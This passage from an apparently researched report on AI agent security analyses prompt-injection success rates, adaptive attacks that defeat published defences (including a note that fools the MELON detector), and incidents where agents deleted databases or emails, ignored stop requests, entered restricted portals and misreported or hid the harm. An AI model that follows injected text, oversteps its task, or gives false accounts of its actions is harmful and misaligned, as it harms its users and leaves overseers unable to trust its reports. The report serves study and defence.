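Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the combined action of all the drones, and C is a safety cost, such as a penalty for coming too close to another drone. The discount factor γ gives later costs less weight, and E averages over chance events. The attack must also keep the team's reward close to normal, so that anyone who monitors only the reward will not notice the attack.

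Much of the objection is right, because the older field did look beyond single predictions. Zhu and colleagues judge this attack by its total cost over a whole run, and no single step has to look wrong. The attack also takes account of the other drones, which may compensate for a misled teammate. They prove an upper limit on the added cost that grows with the square of the number of misled drones but only in proportion to ε. They also cite earlier attacks in which a compromised agent's influence spread through harmless teammates.

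But most of the other defaults remain. The attacker is still an outsider who makes small changes to sensor readings, and ε limits each change. A web page with planted instructions isn't a slightly altered version of anything, and Vaid's agents had no attacker to do the maximising.

The cost function C is another difficulty, because it depends only on the current state and action, and someone has to write it down before the test begins. For drones, the designer only has to choose a safe distance, since the positions in the current state are enough to detect a near-collision. For Ana's email, the current state would also have to record what the assistant had read and who was allowed to know it. The mathematics allows this, for example through information-flow labels, but the designer would have to label every document and decide in advance which disclosures count as harm.

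## What does a measured attack success rate say about an agent?

Once testers have decided what counts as harm, they usually run many attacks on an agent and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Researchers testing image classifiers reported a similar measure, the share of test images on which an attacker with a budget of ε could cause an error. Two groups that used the same images and ε could compare their defences directly. An agent's rate is harder to interpret because it depends on which texts the testers wrote and how many times they tried.

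### Why text has no ε

For images, keeping a change within ε is a rough proxy for keeping the meaning the same. No measure of distance works this way for text. Adding one zero turns an invoice for €480 into one for €4,800, while an attacker can reword a whole email without changing what it asks for.

Rando and colleagues observe that researchers who attack language models almost always let the attacker write anything. Without a limit, the researchers have to decide which attacks count. For example, a model that repeats a harmful text at a user's request has produced harmful text, but the researchers have learned nothing new about its weaknesses.

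For an agent, the measured rate is also only a lower bound on the success rate a better attacker could achieve. For the toy classifier with four pixels, a short calculation proved that no attack below a certain budget could work. Nobody can check every possible email this way, so a low rate may mean that the agent is robust or that the testers didn't find the attacks that work.

A budget still makes sense for cameras and other sensors. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what each action will do. The attacker can change each value in the camera image by at most ε but cannot move the robot or anything around it. The camera still faces a real situation, so there is a correct answer.

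They also show that ε can sensibly be as large as ε₀/2, where the images of any two different situations differ by at least ε₀. Within that limit, an altered image is never closer to the image of another situation than to its own original, so it still has one correct reading. Attacks within such limits can do serious damage. One makes the robot plan from a position it isn't in. Another makes the simulator predict the wrong effect for each action, so a robot trained in it might learn to speed up when it should stop. The tested models became significantly more robust when the part that processes images was trained on such attacks.

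This budget describes a real attacker only if the attacker can't do anything more harmful than the budget allows. For example, someone who can reach the camera could also cover it.

### What real attackers do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this kind of objection to most work on small perturbations in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real product that an attacker could only attack with changes nobody would notice, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture badly to get past a copyright detector, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can write a message from scratch. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

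They also tested Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its budget despite many attempts. They changed the background of each image without limit but left the digit alone. People could still read the digits, but the network's robustness fell to 0%.

They also objected that the standard robustness score is an average. It starts from randomly chosen inputs, so it measures how often an attack works on a typical input but guarantees nothing about the worst one. It also ignores an attacker who submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many published defences made this attack easier by making the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had helped to popularise the budget, thought the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison, a more robust model with lower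 ordinary accuracy was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines what attackers do in practice. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of an attack that used gradients, the slopes of the loss that guide attacks on images. They then examined webpages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about, some 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

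In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. A query count, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, therefore does not measure working time, which may cost an attacker more than the queries. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

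Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may use gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they would like research on how to recognise such attacks afterwards. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding for network intrusion detection systems, and adds that outsiders usually cannot query those systems. It reports no new search for incidents, so the evidence is still mostly from 2022.

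### Ten out of ten

Simple attacks became more rewarding once models could spend money and send email. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer for its user. The researchers made up a refrigerator product, built a website for it and wrote Reddit posts linking to the site. In all ten trials, the agent read a post, followed the link and gave away the user's credit card number and address. When the researchers gave the agent the link directly, the attack failed in all ten trials.

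The agent also downloaded and ran an unknown file from a deliberately suspicious site in ten out of ten trials, and sent phishing emails to the user's contacts in another ten out of ten. The posts that worked best had no pictures and hardly any explanation, just an instruction to visit the site. The attacks required no understanding of machine learning, and the researchers didn't know how the agent worked internally.

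Ten trials are enough to show that the Reddit post mattered. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and no successes in ten are compatible with a rate as high as 31%. But the trials began with the agent already looking at the post. Li and colleagues avoided planting posts on busy pages, where real users' agents might have found them, so they did not measure how often an agent would encounter one. If an agent encountered one in every 1,000 shopping requests, even a 100% success rate would mean one theft per 1,000 requests. The agent dates from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

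Rando and colleagues would count such an experiment as useful even without a precise measure of robustness, because the potential harm is clear and immediate. They worry more about research that aims to measure progress. They argue that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field moved from classifiers to language models. Deciding whether text is "harmful" takes judgement, whereas a classifier's error is easy to define. An algorithm reliably finds strong attacks for images, but for text people still find better attacks by hand than algorithms do, so developers have no standard attack to train or test a defence against.

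Many testers ask a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and an attack may fool the judge as well. A defence that used the same judge to filter its outputs would get a perfect score by definition. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another group that repeats a test may be testing a different system.

Agents avoid part of this difficulty because a program can check whether money has left an account, as AgentDojo does, so nobody has to judge how harmful a paragraph is. Strong attacks are still just as hard to find, and a published rate can become outdated as soon as the company changes the model or the filters around it. The problems may well look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, a more optimistic view that Rando and colleagues also report, but that doesn't make the new results easier to compare.

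### One percent, a hundred times

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate in tests against an attacker who adapts and combines known techniques. Whether 1% is low depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

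For p = 0.01 this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A spammer can send 500 emails for almost nothing, but an attacker who needs a new account for every attempt, or who triggers an alarm with each failure, may never make 69 attempts.

The formula fails when attempts are not independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose testers attack two agents in 100 scenarios each and measure a 1% attack success rate for both. Every attempt against agent A has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, while attacks against agent B always work in one scenario and never in the other 99.

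| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt | 1% | 1% |
| Scenarios broken after 100 attempts in each | 63% | 1% |
| First attempt by someone who knows the weakest scenario | 1% | 100% |

Most users would be safer with agent B, but a company whose daily work resembles the weak scenario would have no protection. An average over a fixed test set cannot distinguish between the two agents.

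Real agents fall somewhere in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

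Dependence can also help the attacker. Someone who sees why an email failed can write a better one, and the formula then underestimates the danger. A text that works on one user's agent may also work on thousands of other agents that run the same model. Testers will see neither effect if they run each text from a fixed list only once.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers on adversarial examples learned early that they had to test a defence against attacks designed for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examines nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and reports that its attacks got past seven of them. Some defences only made the gradient of the loss useless to the standard attacks. The adversarial examples still existed, and attackers could find them in other ways.

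Adaptive evaluation is meant to prevent this mistake. The testers study the defence, adapt their attack to it and try hard to break it. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, they assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers working on language models had forgotten this lesson. Many developers tested their defences with fixed lists of old attacks that had worked against other models. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

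All their attacks run in a loop that proposes texts, scores the results and uses the best texts to propose better ones. One version follows gradients. Another trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks. A third, search, has a language model vary the most successful texts. The fourth uses people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack | Success rate |
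|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
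| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

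On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The successful attack texts were often mundane. One was a claim that company policy required the agent to delete a certain file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A detector that blocked such sentences would also block much ordinary office mail.

The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of how the defence works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. MELON runs the agent normally and records its tool calls, then runs it again with a request only to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of an injected instruction. With full knowledge of this method, the search found that it could add a note telling any system summarising the text to ignore the instruction.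 The injected call then appeared only in the first run, so the two runs no longer matched.

On a selected set of scenarios, the contest participants together succeeded in every one, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. With images, by contrast, algorithms easily beat people. A developer who tests an agent only with automated attacks may therefore measure a reassuringly low success rate when a few patient people could achieve a higher one.

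Each of these rates comes from a search over many texts with plenty of computing power, so they do not estimate everyday risk. The attacks on detectors also had access to the detector's confidence. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and did not study how much effort that takes. They agree that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues go further and see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because those are the common ones. Both positions are reasonable. A test with known attacks shows how well an agent resists people who copy them, and is misleading only when a developer presents the result as protection against everyone.

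All 12 defences are meant to make the model behave as intended or to recognise hostile text. None of them is a reference monitor, so the results are a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but they do not show how well a monitor would withstand attacks. To measure that, testers would have to attack a monitor just as persistently.

### Injection rates in 2026

AI companies now publish injection rates in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. The table combines figures from VentureBeat, TechFeed and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for three Anthropic models and one OpenAI model.

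| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | 15 | 5.5% |
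| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by the user | 1 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 1 | 3.77% |

Reported single-attempt attack success rates for Opus 4.8 include 0.5% and 7.03%, so a buyer who saw only one could misjudge the risk by a factor of 14. The lower rate is an average over coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, from a benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The higher rate, which VentureBeat took from the May 2026 card, covers only coding and was measured with an attacker that adapts to the model.

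Comparisons between cards are just as risky. In coding, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, while the later Opus 4.8 failed 7% of the time on the first attempt. The newer model may have become worse, but a stronger attack would produce the same numbers. The change from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence of progress because both results come from the same benchmark. A series of results from one benchmark tends to be short, however. According to TechFeed, this benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had become nearly too good to measure.

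The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most striking result, in which no attack on an agent using a web browser succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. This result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios, and it is not evidence about dissimilar ones, which are common on the web. Still, it is a large improvement on the agent that entered a credit card number at a fake refrigerator shop in ten out of ten attempts. Newer models have since been released, including Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in September.

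An attack's success rate can depend heavily on where the text comes from. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find injections, and its attacks worked about 75 times as often when the instruction was hidden in a web page, file or tool output as when it came from the user. TechRepublic points out that these rates are not the probability of a breach in a real product. A breach also requires that the hostile text reach the agent, and that the agent have access to something worth stealing and a way to get it out.

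Researchers have paid much less attention to those later steps. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with hostile inputs, such as injections and jailbreaks, and only 4.7% dealt mainly with actions, such as tool misuse or sandbox escapes.

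## How much documented harm had no attacker, and what caused it?

A no-attacker failure is harm that an agent causes, such as deleting files or sending money to a stranger, when nobody supplied a malicious input or component. Researchers have collected enough incident reports to compare these failures with attacks, and have recreated some of the incidents to test what caused them.

### Three accidents

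In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The project was under a code freeze, which forbids changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

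Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent had been doing development work in the same database that the live site used. Replit responded by automatically separating development and live databases, improving recovery, and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked, but such accounts are poor evidence. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, one model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

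In February 2026 OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. Her instruction, quoted in Willison (2026), was to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program compacted the context, replacing older text with a summary to make room, and by Yue's account her instruction was lost. She sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer and stopped it.

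Yue was not sure that compaction was the whole explanation. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but may have missed one. Her trouble stopping the agent fits a wider pattern. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 reported failures and concluded that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how the agent is set up, as well as on the model.

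The same month, a trading bot accidentally gave away its entire holding, worth about $441,000. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) identifies the bot as Lobstar Wilde, built by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. According to SolanaFloor, a stranger on X told the bot that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, a little over $300 in cryptocurrency. The bot was trying to send tokens of about that value.

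ChainCatcher gives two explanations. The bot should have sent about 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,283, which suggests a mistake with decimal places. Pash's own analysis was that the bot restarted after a tool error and recovered its personality but not the state of its wallet. Both could be true, since a bot that remembered its balance might have noticed that it was giving everything away. The stranger may have invented the uncle, but that would not explain why the bot sent a thousand times what he asked for.

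### Two catalogues

For their ROGUE-AI project, Wang and colleagues found 253 reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, checked each against the most detailed source available, and corrected 76 of them. According to one headline, for example, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

In 199 of the confirmed incidents, an action the agent chose caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of these, 72 caused realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence in actual use. Sixty-two of the 72 involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, researchers' demonstrations on shipped products involved an attacker in 88 of 89 cases and prompt injection in 76.

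Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents. In 23, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or the wrong amount of money. In 21, it took a consequential step that a human process would have required someone to confirm or limit. It went beyond its task in ten and broke an explicit rule in seven.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports a different balance. It has 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. A generative AI system acted as an agent in 336 of them, and 81 of those 336 involved realised harm. Adding up the paper's detailed counts gives 44 harms from attacks in the wild and 34 from failures without an attacker. The other three came from security research that affected real people. In one, a researcher's code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to it.

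| | ROGUE-AI | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2025 to October 2026 | 2022 to early September 2026 |
| Realised harms by agents | 72 | 81 |
| Without an attacker | 62 (86%) | 34 (42%) |
| With an attacker | 10 (14%) | 44 (54%) |
| From security research | Counted separately | 3 (4%) |

### Why the counts differ

Different inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap. ROGUE-AI leaves out incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. The registry includes them, so a criminal's use of an agent to break into companies can count as an attack. Its published counts do not show how many of the 44 attacks were of this kind.

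ROGUE-AI also lists ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately from the 72 harms. If all ten caused harm, the share of harms without an attacker would fall from 86% to 76%. The registry drew on 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and threat intelligence, which tend to describe attacks.

The registry also starts and ends earlier than ROGUE-AI's catalogue, so it covers less of the period in which no-attacker incidents became common. The catalogue has 13 such incidents from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Attacks increased much less, from 50 to 59.

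Both sets of labels involve judgement. A language model relabelled ROGUE-AI's 72 harms without seeing the original labels, and agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases. Even if all six disagreements were attacks wrongly labelled as accidents, 56 of the 72 would still have had no attacker. A second person reviewed every label in the registry but could see the first person's decisions, so the review does not measure how often two people would independently agree.

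Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. This conflict of interest could affect which events they collected and how they classified them, because the company may benefit from a long list of attacks. However, the researchers also emphasise failures without an attacker and criticise tests that ignore such failures.

ROGUE-AI's rules are more relevant to a company worried about its own agents, because they exclude agents run by criminals. But even by the registry's lower figure, about two in five realised harms had no attacker, so a threat model that considers only attacks leaves out far too much.

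Whether a harm had "no attacker" also depends on whether a model can be an attacker. ROGUE-AI counts an agent that leaves its task by its own choice as a no-attacker case. Even if all ten harms from agents exceeding their tasks were counted as attacks by the model, at least 52 of the 72 harms would still have had no attacker.

### Why neither count gives a failure rate

A failure rate needs a denominator, and nobody knows how many tasks agents performed or how many of them contained hostile text. Suppose agents performed 100 million tasks, 100,000 of them with hostile text. Take ROGUE-AI's 62 harms without an attacker and ten with one:

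| | Tasks | Harms | Harms per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile text | 99,900,000 | 62 | 0.6 |
| Hostile text | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |

With these invented numbers, accidents cause six times as much documented harm as attacks, but a task with hostile text is about 160 times as dangerous as one without. Defenders need both comparisons, and the catalogues only help with the first.

Reports are also a biased sample of events. Owners quickly notice a missing database but may not notice that a thief has copied one, so successful attacks could be more common than either catalogue suggests. Researchers who publish often also have a large effect on the figures. The registry's largest source, the security blog Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records of agents acting, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding the blog raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%.

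Such shares can easily mislead, as the registry's figures on autonomy show. Realised harm appears in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But most records about assistants describe flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated, while most of those about fully autonomous systems describe attacks in the wild or accidents. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that autonomy caused the difference.

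### METR's list

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards, and companies shared the other two anonymously. The list excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR scores each incident separately on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it concealed. In 25 cases the agent did both.

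This list shows that agents sometimes knowingly do what their users do not want, with no outsider directing them. It cannot settle the disagreement between the catalogues, because it is not a sample of harms. It excludes mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong database, and includes some agents that cheated in a test without hurting anyone. It also reflects which companies publish such cases, since 21 of the 44 incidents come from one company's system cards.

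### Rebuilding an incident

An incident report usually describes an outcome and suggests a cause. Wang and colleagues test the suggestion by building two offline copies of the situation that differ only in the hazard, the part of the environment that the report blames. For each model, they estimate

τ = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(¬H))

Here h is the harm and H is the hazard. The notation do(H) means that the experimenters added the hazard, and do(¬H) that they removed it. If the hazard causes the harm, the model should do more harm in the copy that has the hazard, so τ should be positive.

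In the scenario for the Replit incident, the hazard is a database shared with the live site. During a code freeze, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search function in a demo application. Running the project's tests is a normal way to check a repair, but these tests recreate a table in the shared database, which erases 1,206 records from the live site. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database. After each session, a program checks whether the records are still there, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

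Overall, the five models erased the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the report's explanation. But the result depends on the model, since GPT-5.6-luna never erased the records, even in 60 additional sessions.

The whole study has 108 such replications, covering 96 incidents. Every model ran three times in each condition. Across all replications, the models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and one of 549 without it (0.2%), for a τ of about 0.18.

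The paper's headline figure, that the reported harm was reproduced in 89% of the 108 replications, shows that most of the reports are plausible, but it overstates how often current models repeat the mistakes. The five current models caused harm in 57 replications, and 32 met the study's statistical threshold for supporting the report. The researchers reproduced 39 of the other 51, 23 by using older or weaker models and 16 after changes such as allowing more steps or restoring a missing product detail.

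Some mistakes have largely disappeared. None of the five models repeated the wallet transfer, though a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, did. GPT-5.6-luna did not delete the inbox in any of 30 repeated sessions. Other mistakes remain very common. In September 2026 Australia opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. In the replication, the five models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of 30 control sessions.

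Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. A developer therefore cannot remove most of the risk by switching among these models. But newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 63 of the replications and caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, while the five older models ranged from 15% to 35% on the same 63.

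### What changed the outcome

To find out why the agents caused harm, the researchers took the replications that each model had repeated most often and changed one thing at a time. The table shows the range across the five models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| The user restates the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe method exists, but the task does not mention it | 67–100% |
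| A note states the hazard | 58–82% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |
| A note states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

The last note worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in only one of 40 sessions. In the Replit replication, this note says that the tests drop the production database. The neutral note was equally long but did not mention the hazard, so interrupting the agent does not by itself explain the improvement. Stating the consequence also mattered, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of sessions when the note gave only the fact.

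Restating the rule helped much less. An agent under a code freeze may treat running a test as allowed because it has not identified that the test changes the live system, and repeating the rule does not supply that information.

The researchers also stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and let the same model choose again, several times, with one thing changed. At least one change removed the harm in 118 sessions. Removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it, was enough in 63. In 53, the agent had not seen the hazard, and a warning at either of two points reduced the harm by at least half. Restating the rule worked in 32. These groups overlap because more than one change could work in the same session.

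Some cases had causes other than ignorance. In 42 sessions, the agent had seen the hazard and kept choosing the harmful step even when a warning came immediately before it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of these. Another 14 sessions involved slips that the model seldom repeated.

A separate review of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found that a tool output had shown the hazard in 64 of them. The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164. Sessions like these would not meet METR's requirement that the agent knowingly act against the user's intention.

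The experiment is good evidence about causes, but the warning is harder to use as a remedy because someone has to know about the hazard to write it. A developer who knows that the tests erase the live database can run them on a separate one instead. Warnings are more useful for dangers that software can detect, such as a command that is about to delete a thousand records. Their effectiveness also depends on the model, and one of the five models still caused harm in 62% of sessions with the full warning.

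### Malicious components

The catalogue could give the impression that attackers matter little. The replications do not support that view.

| Model | No attacker | All attacks | Instructions in untrusted content | Malicious or altered components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
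| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models. This is correct, although the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is only one percentage point. Across all attacks combined, three of the five models did slightly or clearly worse with an attacker than without one.

Malicious components caused harm most often, in 49% to 73% of sessions. A user asks the agent to install a skill or connect a server, and the agent follows the supplier's instructions, as it normally should. In repeated tests, GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 sessions. In 30 of 30 sessions, it also sent mail through a server that secretly added another recipient.

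The results of some of these tests depend more on the component than on the model. The malicious mail server copies every message, so an agent that sends any email causes harm. A more careful model could avoid this only by recognising the server as malicious or sending nothing. In practice, this makes the problem worse for the user, because better judgement when the agent sends the email comes too late.

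These rates apply to cases where the user has already chosen the malicious component, so they are compatible with the small number of attacks among ROGUE-AI's 72 harms. Most users may never encounter such a component, but the model does little to protect those who do.

### How far the replications apply

All the main replications are simulations that use invented data and one simple program to run the agent. Incident reports omit details such as the system prompt and the earlier conversation, so the researchers have to fill them in with neutral guesses. Language models did much of this work. When another model independently rebuilt 11 incidents, the two versions agreed for only six of them on whether the incident could be repeated. A single replication is therefore weak evidence about the incident it imitates, although the large overall difference between the incident and control conditions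 is convincing.

The researchers also ran ten of the destructive replications in two real products, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They turned off the usual approval prompts. In the Replit replication, both agents still stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze. In nine of the ten replications, neither product caused harm in any of its 27 sessions.

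In the tenth, both products caused harm every time. This replication imitates an incident in which an agent reorganised documents stored in Apple's iCloud. Some files on the computer were only placeholders for documents kept online, and the agent copied the placeholders, then deleted the originals. The user had asked for a check that the copies matched, and they did, because each was an exact copy of an empty file. An approval prompt might not have helped here either, since a user who believed the check would probably have approved the deletion.

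The products did about as well as the same models in the simpler program, so the test gives little reason to think the program exaggerated harm. But ten replications and two products cannot show how other agents behave, particularly those with access to payment accounts or large inboxes.

### What benchmarks leave out

Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a widely used benchmark for indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases, each with an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. So it cannot test for any of the 92 failures in the registry that had no attacker.

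InjecAgent was built to test injections, so it reasonably leaves out harm that involves no attacker. But a company is mistaken if it treats a good score as evidence that its agent is safe in general. An agent that ignores every hostile email could still run a test that erases the live database.

Carlini and colleagues recommend adversarial testing even where no attacker exists. It could cover more of these cases if testers gave their imagined attacker different powers. InjecAgent's attacker can only write text, but testers could also vary file locations, permissions and units of currency to find ordinary setups in which a normal task causes damage. Such a search could find the Replit hazard.

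Benchmarks as a whole are less one-sided than InjecAgent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks published by March 2026 and classifies them by what puts the agent under pressure.

| Source of pressure | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Hostile content in the environment | 13 |
| Interaction between agents | 9 |
| The task or its incentives | 8 |
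| The agent's own tendencies | 6 |
| A user with a harmful request | 4 |

Seventeen benchmarks therefore depend on a hostile user or hostile content, and 14 need neither. The nine with several agents are mixed. But many of the 14 don't test for the kinds of accidents in the catalogues. Three put simulated robots among household dangers, and the six on the agent's own tendencies test for behaviour such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools in isolated containers, is closer to everyday work. Even harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of its safety-relevant tasks.

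Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings (0.10, where 0 means none and 1 means identical rankings). They conclude that resisting injections and behaving well without an attacker are separate abilities. That may be right, but one set of results looks doubtful. Three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, fell for 100% of attacks on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test indirect injection. Scores recorded the wrong way round would produce this pattern. If that happened, correcting them would reverse the study's strongest correlation, which suggests that models that resist injections on AgentDojo break more rules under pressure to get results.

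The review's list of missing tests does not depend on those scores. No benchmark mainly tests whether an agent behaves consistently when a request is reworded, or whether one early mistake spreads through a long plan. Seven benchmarks focus on memory, and almost all of those focus on attacks such as poisoning. None tests whether an agent still follows its user's instructions after the program compacts its context, which Yue's agent apparently failed to do.

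## What do MITRE ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists contain?

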